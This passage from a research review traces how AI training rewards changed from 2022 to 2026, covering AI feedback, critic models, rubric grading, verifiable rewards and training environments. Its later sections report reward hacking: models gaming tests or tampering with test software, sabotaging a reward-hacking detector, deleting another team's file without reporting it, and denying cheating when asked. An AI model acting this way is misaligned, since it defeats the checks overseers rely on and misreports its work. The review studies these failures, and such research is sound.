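People still did a lot of the rating. The researchers combined 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by a model with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. Crowdworkers then judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness ratings, at a similar level of helpfulness. It was also almost never evasive.

The feedback model also had exploitable quirks. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock phrases telling users they were valued and cared for, much as its predecessor had habitually recommended therapy. Changing who gave the ratings had corrected the evasiveness, but the assistant still learned to use phrases that scored well.

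### Models that help raters find faults

OpenAI kept human raters but gave them an AI assistant. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads an answer and comments on its faults. Cotra had expected the baseline recipe to include simple AI help of this kind.

To get reliable training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated several critiques of each altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique identified it. OpenAI trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning.

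CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For mistakes that ChatGPT made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time. The researchers noted that the contractors made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the relevant software library, and that better reviewers surely exist. But the contractors came from the same pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data, so the bugs they missed are a fair guide to the errors in that data.

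CriticGPT also reviewed training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When it flagged a problem, a person rechecked the answer and, in 24% of these cases, lowered the rating substantially. When a second rater checked answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Still, it shows that ordinary rating had missed many serious faults.

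CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ratings made with this help lead to a better model, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They warned that a critic might introduce new biases, and they used mostly short programs. Cotra's argument that better raters do not remove the incentive to deceive also applies to assisted raters, unless the critic finds everything the model in training could hide.

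### Specialist judges

For professional work, the obvious remedy is to hire professionals as raters. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare measurement of how consistently experts judge long pieces of work. It presents OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or preparing a sales forecast. The tasks take an experienced person seven hours on average. Specialists compare a model's finished work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The comparisons are used to evaluate models, not to train them.

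Each expert gives the model's work a score of 1 if it is better, 0 if it is worse and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Across a published set of 220 tasks, the average was 70.8%. If two people chose among the three verdicts at random, they would score about 56%. The contractors who compared WebGPT's answers in 2021 agreed 73% of the time, on a slightly different measure. Professional experience evidently doesn't make hard comparisons unanimous, and some of the disagreement concerns style and layout, where there may be no right answer.

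Judging took less time, relative to doing the work, than WebGPT had suggested. GDPval's experts spent a little over an hour on each comparison, perhaps a sixth or a seventh of the time needed to do the work, while for WebGPT's raters the share was two-thirds. At an hour per comparison and $50 an hour, a dataset as large as WebGPT's would cost just over $1 million, although experienced lawyers and engineers would charge more.

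OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with each other, and had only about two-thirds of their advantage over random guessing. It was least reliable on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models, probably because models tend to favour output like their own. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading.

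### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric divides one large judgment into many small ones. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a set of health conversations in which physicians have listed what a good reply should and should not contain. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a model decides only whether the reply meets it. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the rule for combining the results:

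score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available)

In an invented example, a person who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. The reply warns them about bleeding and tells them to ask a pharmacist.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin | 10 | Yes | 10 |
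| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 6 | Yes | 6 |
| Lists signs of serious bleeding that need urgent care | 4 | No | 0 |
| States that an occasional ibuprofen is safe with warfarin | −8 | No | 0 |

The score is 16 / 20, or 0.8. If the reply also claimed that an occasional tablet was safe, the score would fall to (16 − 8) / 20, or 0.4. A reply that made only the false claim would score −0.4. HealthBench averages the scores for all conversations and limits the average to between 0 and 1.

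Developers can use the same rubric score as a reward, which allows reinforcement learning on questions that have no single correct answer. The rubric score replaces the reward model's score, and developers can keep the penalty for drifting from the starting model. But small grading errors then matter more. Suppose the reply tells the person to "watch for unusual symptoms", and a lenient grader accepts this as a list of the signs of bleeding. The score rises from 0.8 to 1.0, and training makes such vague sentences more common. A reply that gives a wrong dose also loses no points if no criterion mentions doses.

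### Agreement on single criteria

Physicians often disagree even about these small judgments. In Hisada and colleagues' Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians independently judged whether replies met 911 criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them. Their kappa was 0.51, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Researchers usually report macro-F1 for automated graders. F1 combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds, and macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met". A perfect grader scores 1, and a coin toss scores about 0.5 if the two verdicts are equally common. HealthBench reported 0.709 for its grader, a version of GPT-4.1, measured against physicians' verdicts. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of the same data and got 0.707. The two Japanese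 physicians scored 0.756 against each other, so on this rough comparison the model was not far behind.

Newer graders have done better on other rubrics. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, an automated judge scored 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another, over 82,500 decisions. Splitting the judgment into smaller questions also seems to help. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a grader that answered many yes-or-no questions about health advice reached a kappa of 0.787 with a panel of six experts, compared with 0.431 for one that applied general principles to the whole reply.

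A grader can agree closely with experts and still be wrong, because it can share their mistakes. High agreement is also weak evidence of how the grader will perform once a model has trained against it, since a grader that is right about ordinary answers may still have a few weaknesses that the model would find during reinforcement learning.

### Inherited errors and new ones

Model graders share several human weaknesses. Earlier research described in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) compared human and model judges and found that appeals to authority and attractive formatting could sway judgments, and that judges could overlook misinformation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists biases toward answers that are long, are sycophantic or contain claims about their own high quality. It treats the judge's score as the sum of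 quality, bias and random noise, so training can raise the score by increasing the bias instead of the quality.

A rubric can also rest on assumptions that are wrong in another country. HealthBench's criteria often presuppose particular medicines, guidelines and emergency numbers. When Hisada and colleagues compared a plain Japanese translation with one that physicians had adapted to Japan, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the altered criteria. Grading the same replies again changed 7.3%. Criteria in the plain translation sometimes penalised advice that was correct in Japan, much as Cotra's imagined raters penalised a true belief they did not share. The ranking of the 18 models tested changed little, so the ranking alone would not have revealed these errors.

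The wording of a rubric can make a model sycophantic even when no rater is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote some rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and others that played them down, then trained a small model on each. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasised these values had produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The effect is modest, and the researchers had searched for values likely to cause trouble. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows how a well-meant instruction can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

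Models used as judges can favour answers from related models, an error that human raters don't make in the same form. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that these judges accepted wrong answers from their own model family at rates of up to 50%, even when the criteria were objective.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n judges then has an error variance of

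ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

If judges' errors are independent, averaging four judges reduces the error variance to 0.25 times that of a single judge. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, four judges reduce it only to 0.625 times, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.5. Correlations between models may well be substantial. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models, which found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

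*Judging the Judges* (2026) tried combining judges in rubric-based training. This reduced the biases of individual judges but not the ones they shared. The method also discards the attempts on which judges disagree most, which could include some where only one judge correctly spotted a danger. Replacing many human raters with a few similar models may reduce random mistakes, which tend to average out anyway, while leaving more of the systematic kind.

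### What people still do

Leading companies keep their detailed training recipes private, so outsiders cannot tell how many human ratings they still use. In the preference data for Claude 2, in 2023, people judged helpfulness and a model judged harmlessness, as in Constitutional AI. In May 2025, OpenAI described a wider mixture. People or existing models wrote example answers for the new model to imitate, and reinforcement learning then rewarded answers for being correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules and popular with users. OpenAI did not say how much each of these counted or how much of the scoring people did. Its staff also spent a lot of time trying out each new model before release, and after the GPT-4o episode the company promised to give their impressions more weight.

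Automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, have replaced human raters for another part of the scoring. Where no such check exists, people can influence the reward by writing or approving the criteria instead of judging each answer. This still counts as human judgment in Cotra's sense, but people make far fewer decisions per training episode.

Models have also begun to draft the criteria. For the Japanese version of HealthBench, GPT-5.5 proposed changes to each criterion and cited sources for them. Specialist physicians accepted 81% of its proposals, kept the plain translation for most of the rest, and wrote 4.4% of the criteria themselves. Because a physician who starts from a model's draft may accept it too readily, Hisada and colleagues had two other physicians review the result without knowing who or what had written each criterion. These reviewers approved 93.6% of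 the criteria without changes.

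## Automatically checked results as a main source of reward, 2024 to 2026

Even with a rubric, a person or a model has to judge whether an answer meets each criterion. For some tasks, a short program can compute the score instead, by comparing a number with the known answer to a maths problem or by running code on test cases. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward. Game-playing systems had long trained on such scores, and Cotra's recipe had always allowed them. From 2024, developers of language models began to rely on them heavily.

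In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about the method. In November, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, released Tülu 3 along with its data and code. In the last stage of training, Tülu 3 received a reward only when a program confirmed its answer. The institute called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which became the common name for the method.

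In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a much fuller account of a leading model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described two models that started from the same pretrained network. R1-Zero, an experiment, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no human examples to imitate. R1, the finished product, was also trained with imitation and some preference rewards.

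### Scoring by rule

The reasoning questions came from fields where a program can check answers. Guo and colleagues collected 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. A maths answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A contest program had to pass hidden tests of correctness and speed. R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in separately marked places, but no rule was used to score the quality of the reasoning.

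A model could sometimes earn the reward by luck. The science questions had four to eight options, so a blind guess would be right between an eighth and a quarter of the time, and training would then reinforce whatever reasoning came before it. On average, training still favors sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer more often.

The team avoided reward models for these questions because they had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs, and retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken a lot of computing power. They also left out mathematical proofs, which they had no easy way to check.

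### Learning from a group of attempts

DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. R1-Zero wrote 16, with enough randomness that they differed.
2. A program scores each answer.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

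The third step produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The scores are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

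| Correct attempts out of eight | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on the model, and so does a rare failure. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from, so the most useful questions are ones it sometimes gets right.

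The fourth step limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. Write w for the probability of an attempt under the current model divided by its probability when the model produced it, and A for its advantage. The algorithm maximises the average of

min( w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β·KL

where "clip" keeps w within the stated range and KL measures drift from a reference model. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, a correct attempt earns no further credit once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. DeepSeek used a much looser limit for R1, with ε at 10, because a tight one discarded what the model could have learned from many tokens.

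The penalty for drift was also weak. For R1-Zero, its coefficient β was 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could move far from where it began. In the summarisation work of 2020, that kind of drift had made the reward model's scores unreliable. A program that checks answers by comparing two numbers doesn't have this problem, because it is just as accurate on unfamiliar answers.

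GRPO also omits the running prediction of the final reward that Cotra included in her sketch of Alex. The older algorithm used for InstructGPT uses a second network to make this prediction. Guo and colleagues found the prediction difficult for long reasoning, because a model may later correct or contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO uses the group average instead, but this gives every part of an attempt the same credit, including any mistaken steps in an attempt that ends with a correct answer.

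R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised version of DeepSeek's paper. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $200,000, not counting pretraining or staff. Collecting as many comparisons as WebGPT did, with an expert spending an hour on each, would cost about five times as much.

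### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer, and did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix this:

1. Imitation of a few thousand examples of reasoning. Most began as correct answers from R1-Zero, which people and another model then rewrote in a more natural style.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, with the same rules as before and an extra reward for keeping to one language.
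3. More imitation, using about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation. For the reasoning examples, the team sampled many answers from the model and kept only correct ones.
4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request. Rules still scored the reasoning, while reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

The table shows how three scores changed. Codeforces is a programming-contest site with chess-style ratings. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a GPT-4 model rates the tested model's answer above a reference answer, after correcting for answer length.

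| Version | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |

The finished model, R1, performed about as well as the December 2024 version of o1, which scored 79.2% on AIME and had a Codeforces rating of 2061. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8%, well below R1-Zero's 88.1%, so making the model more pleasant to use may have reduced its mathematical ability.

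The preference rewards in the fourth stage came mostly from another model. DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier assistant, compared each pair of answers four times, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner to train the helpfulness reward model. The team used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, gives a similar explanation for the order of the stages, in which training begins with rule-based rewards while the model's reasoning is still fragile and adds preference rewards once it is solid.

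The large final gain on AlpacaEval should be read with some caution. DeepSeek-V3 made its comparisons using a prompt format from Arena-Hard, another benchmark that uses a model as the judge, so R1 was trained to score well with a judge much like the ones that tested it. But R1 also did well with human voters, sharing first place in Chatbot Arena's style-corrected ranking a week after its release.

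R1-Zero falls outside Cotra's recipe because it was trained on automatic rewards alone. R1 fits better, since its training combined automatic scores with judgments of quality on many kinds of request. But Cotra had expected human feedback to be especially important, whereas in R1 people mainly rewrote and checked examples, and programs and models gave nearly all the rewards. R1 therefore followed the recipe if any mixture of judged and measured results counts, but had already moved some way from it if people's opinions must be central, as the name suggests.

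### Written reasoning in place of a hidden memory

Alex was supposed to handle long tasks with a hidden state and a separate store of saved memories. R1-Zero had neither, but it wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer. That text served as its memory, because a transformer can look back over its own output.

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, although the reward did not favor longer answers. Words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times more frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped, so some of the late change may reflect the higher limit.

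Guo and colleagues describe this behaviour as emerging from the rewards. Pretraining must also have contributed a good deal. The base model had been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, and some web pages in its data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones.

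Cotra had come close to this idea when she described Alex writing notes to itself, but those notes supplemented a memory that nobody could read. She didn't describe a model that learns to do much of its thinking in text by having a program mark its answers right or wrong.

Written reasoning gives developers a partial view of how a model reached its answer, which the baseline recipe did not provide. It can mislead, though, because a reward for the final answer doesn't require the reasoning to be honest, complete or even legible. R1-Zero received full reward for a correct answer even when its reasoning mixed languages. Rewarding R1 for keeping to one language made it easier to follow but slightly less accurate. R1 also has a conversational style and often refers to itself as "I", partly because DeepSeek edited examples to use that style, which users find engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that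 this style may lead people to trust the model more than they should.

### Why mathematics and programming moved fastest

In 2022, the Cambridge student gave the recipe almost no chance, citing unreliable human feedback and sparse rewards. Contest mathematics problems have known answers, so rewards for solving them don't depend on human feedback. Pretraining makes rewards less sparse because the model already succeeds occasionally.

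Before reinforcement learning, the model solved AIME problems 15.6% of the time on average. If it solves a problem at that rate, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.844^16, or about 93%. For a problem that it solves once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 1.6%, so most of the computing power goes to groups of attempts that all fail, from which the model learns nothing. The model therefore improves first on problems it can already sometimes solve, and then on harder ones. R1-Zero quickly reached 90% or more on the easier problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions, while its accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

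Checks also have to be fast. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on realistic software engineering because the tests ran so slowly that they held up training. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. On AIME, R1's score was about twice DeepSeek-V3's. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored only 16.0% on AIME, did slightly better than R1 on the software problems.

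The range of results that computers can check has grown since then. DeepSeek left proofs out in January 2025, but a computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a formal language. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version was ready the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, more than any referee could read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, following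 several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The two proofs show that even at the edge of human knowledge, a correct answer can be very hard to find but easy to confirm, as Xander123 had argued in reply to the student. Neither proof is evidence about how the companies trained their models. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and choosing which theorem to attempt still takes judgment.

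Research outside mathematics also has some measurable results. Cotra suggested rewarding copies of Alex for the efficiency of the chips they designed, the performance of the models they trained, whether experiments supported their hypotheses, and how much money they made per day. A computer can score a model within minutes after training, while a hypothesis about ageing might take years to test. This difference favours the lower bar Cotra later set, which was to automate AI research first.

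### The gap with open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly.

In R1's training, skill in mathematics carried over only weakly to the kind of request that people usually make. R1-Zero, which trained only on checkable questions, scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval, while DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model, scored 70.0%. Some of that difference must come from presentation, since R1-Zero's answers were hard to read. The second stage of R1's training is a cleaner test because the model could already write readable answers. During that stage, it gained 15 points on the AIME mathematics test and about six on AlpacaEval, and lost almost four on Arena-Hard.

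DeepSeek made up most of the difference with imitation and preference rewards, so open-ended performance can improve a lot even when no program can check the answer. But developers can't push those methods as far. R1-Zero trained against rules for more than 10,000 steps and was still improving late in the run, whereas R1 could train on preference rewards for only a few hundred steps before it began to exploit them. Guo and colleagues call scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable score an open problem. Developers are trying to solve it with rubrics and model graders, and a grader that stayed reliable through long training would narrow the gap.

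The argument is weaker as a prediction about which jobs AI will automate, because much open-ended work contains parts that a program can check. A report on a drug trial may involve statistics, code and references that a computer can verify, even if judging its conclusions takes an expert. But these checks can leave out what matters most, and training a model on them can lead it to neglect whatever they leave out.

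### Cheating on automatic checks

Even a perfectly accurate automatic check can measure the wrong thing. If a program has to pass 20 tests, a model can earn full marks by solving the problem, by writing code that recognises those 20 inputs, or by tampering with the software that runs the tests.

Group training makes this worse on difficult tasks. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail without cheating and the eighth passes by cheating. The cheat has an advantage of +2.65, the largest in the earlier table. On an easy task that the other seven solve, the cheat would get the same score as they do, so training would not favour it. Training therefore reinforces any cheat a model finds most strongly when developers give it problems that are too hard for it to solve.

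In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat during training can also begin to misbehave in ways that training never rewarded. They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat at programming tasks, such as making a program quit early with a signal that meant success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Claude's past training that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and when asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

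Ordinary training on human feedback then made this model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. It was simpler and more effective to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model went on cheating, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Apparently the wider misbehaviour came largely from learning to do something the model understood to be forbidden. The experiment shows that the problem can arise in realistic tasks, but not how often it does, because the researchers had chosen vulnerable tasks and taught the model about the cheats.

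Cheating rates vary widely among finished models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
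| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Its definition of cheating is broader than fooling an automatic check. It includes tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

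The range of scores among Google's own models suggests that modern training does not inevitably produce high rates of cheating. The low scores are less reassuring given a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which all five leading models tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). How often a model cheats evidently depends a great deal on the task. Neither test examined training, so the results cannot establish that automatic rewards taught the models to cheat.

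MacDiarmid and colleagues' results give some support to the many researchers who, by Cotra's account in 2022, thought fully automated rewards were riskier than human feedback. But DeepSeek relied on its automatic rules for far longer than on its preference scores, and in the experiments on human approval, models became more persuasive without becoming more correct. A fake pass on a test also leaves evidence in the code, where a developer can find it and repair the test, while a rater who believes a convincing wrong answer may never learn of the mistake. The researchers' ranking concerned how models behave outside their training tasks, and no experiment has yet compared this by training the same model on the same tasks with each kind of reward.

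## Widening the range of training tasks, 2022 to 2026

Cotra assumed that a model would be trained on tasks so varied that narrow tricks would not be enough, but the most general assistants of 2022 were trained only on single replies. Developers have since produced tens of thousands of longer tasks, in which a model repairs software, searches the web or fills in a spreadsheet. It is less clear how much training on some kinds of task improves performance on others.

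### What an environment contains

An environment combines a task with the software in which the model attempts it and a way to score the result. Barber and Denain, in a survey for Epoch AI, gathered views from 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build environments. One of their examples is a copy of Airbnb in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Another is a copy of Excel in which it has to turn raw data into a table of revenue by region, which a program compares with a reference solution. A copied application might support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often holds just one, because setting up another project takes little effort.

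To create software-repair tasks for training the model described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek searched GitHub for bug reports paired with the code changes that fixed them. It kept those with a reasonable description of the bug, a matching fix and tests to check the fix. An agent then installed the software each project depended on and ran the tests.

Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February and the project has 40 tests. Three fail before the original programmer's fix, and all 40 pass after it. DeepSeek accepts an environment only if the fix makes at least one failing test pass and breaks none that passed before, so this one qualifies. During training, the model gets the bug report and the faulty code. It reads the files, runs the program, edits the code and submits its repair. It earns the reward if all 40 tests pass.

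This procedure confirms that the task is possible, but the model may still find a way to cheat. If the project's later history is still on the machine, for example, the model can look up the real fix. By September 2026, DeepSeek had added several rounds of inspection, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes:

1. One agent chooses a starting point in a project and designs the work and the points to check.
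2. A second agent sets up the software, writes the instructions and tests, and removes anything that would give away the solution.
3. Several other agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector reviews the environment and the attempts, looking for factual errors, tests that don't match the instructions and opportunities to cheat.
5. If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it, adjusts anything too easy or too hard, and sends the task back for another inspection.

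Developers also have to get the difficulty of tasks right. Several people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted the model to succeed at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%.

Other people's environments often need repairs too. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe a model that General Reasoning trained in 147 environments, some its own and some published by others. They checked the environments before training and every one to three days during it, and made 305 fixes. The most common fault, found in 60 environments, was that some form of the reference answer leaked to the model. When they closed one shortcut, the model often found another.

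### Tasks from people and tasks from models

Writing a good task takes knowledge of the field and a sense of what current models get wrong. Barber and Denain heard that finding experts was fairly easy but managing them was hard. A company has to motivate its contractors, check their work and make sure they aren't secretly using a language model to do the work.

Developers also deliberately use language models to create training tasks. For Kimi K2, released in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI collected more than 3,000 real software tools from GitHub and had models invent over 20,000 more, in fields from financial trading to robot control. Models then wrote tasks that required these tools and rubrics for judging the results, and simulated both the users and the tools' responses. This produced tens of thousands of examples for imitation training. For reinforcement learning, Moonshot relied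 more on tasks that could be scored reliably, such as mathematics, logic puzzles and real software projects with tests. On subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model compared its own answers.

DeepSeek published a breakdown of the 85,267 agent tasks it used to train V3.2. It took the instructions from the internet or had models write them, and did not use requests from actual users.

| Kind of task | Number | Software the model works in | Instructions |
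|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing material |
| General tasks | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

To make the general tasks, an agent starts with a category such as planning a trip. It gathers data into a database and writes tools for searching it. It then writes a simple task, a program that solves it, and a program that checks the solution. If the check fails, the agent revises the programs until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder, adding tools if necessary. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

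One of these tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second day's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must total less than 350 yuan, both restaurants need at least 4.0 stars, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. If the hotel costs 650 yuan, only one restaurant needs at least 4.0 stars, and the ticket must cost less than 180 yuan. A model may have to search a huge number of combinations, but a short program can check the finished plan.

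A model can write tasks that it usually fails. On a sample of 50 general tasks, the DeepSeek model that generated them solved 12% on the first attempt, while GPT-5 solved 62%. However, the checking program ignores some things a real traveller would care about, such as whether the trip sounds enjoyable.

Newer methods start from less material or different material. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a method that starts with only the name of a field, such as flight booking. It then maps how the tools depend on one another. For example, a booking tool might need a flight number that a search tool returns. Each task is a path through this map, so it can't require a tool that doesn't exist. The project also turned entries in O\*NET, a database of occupations and their tasks, into workplace requests, and used a language model to simulate the tools for them.

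*Agent-R²* (2026) covers office work that ends in a finished file. It finds descriptions of real workflows in web documents, retrieves suitable public files, and has a model write the instructions and a rubric. A model that can read images then judges the finished file. Some environments simulate the person giving the instructions. In *EnvFactory* (2026), the simulated user has its own tools for actions the agent cannot do alone, such as resetting a password or restarting an engine.

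To train V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek collected records from employees and outside partners who used its latest model in their daily work and chose to share them. It then used models to turn the failures in these records into training tasks, with imitation versions of the business software involved. DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithms after pretraining and credits essentially all the gains from that stage to better data and environments. This is the company's own assessment, and the new model also differed from its predecessor in design and pretraining data.

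General Reasoning's 147 environments contained 2,201,439 tasks, but training used only 30,509 of them, or about 1.4%. Software accounted for 48 of the environments, finance for 21, and healthcare and the life sciences for 16. Science and education accounted for only 22 environments but 85% of the tasks. To keep science and education tasks from dominating, the training program sampled an environment first and then a task within it.

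These totals are a poor guide to variety because developers count environments differently. DeepSeek's general environments averaged 2.4 tasks each, and General Reasoning's had about 15,000. Outsiders also can't inspect most of the data. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), reports on five leading families of open models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all show that generated data is central to agent training. But the developers have not released that data or explained in detail how they made it.

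### Suppliers and spending

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to Barber and Denain. These discussions suggest that building training tasks had become an industry.

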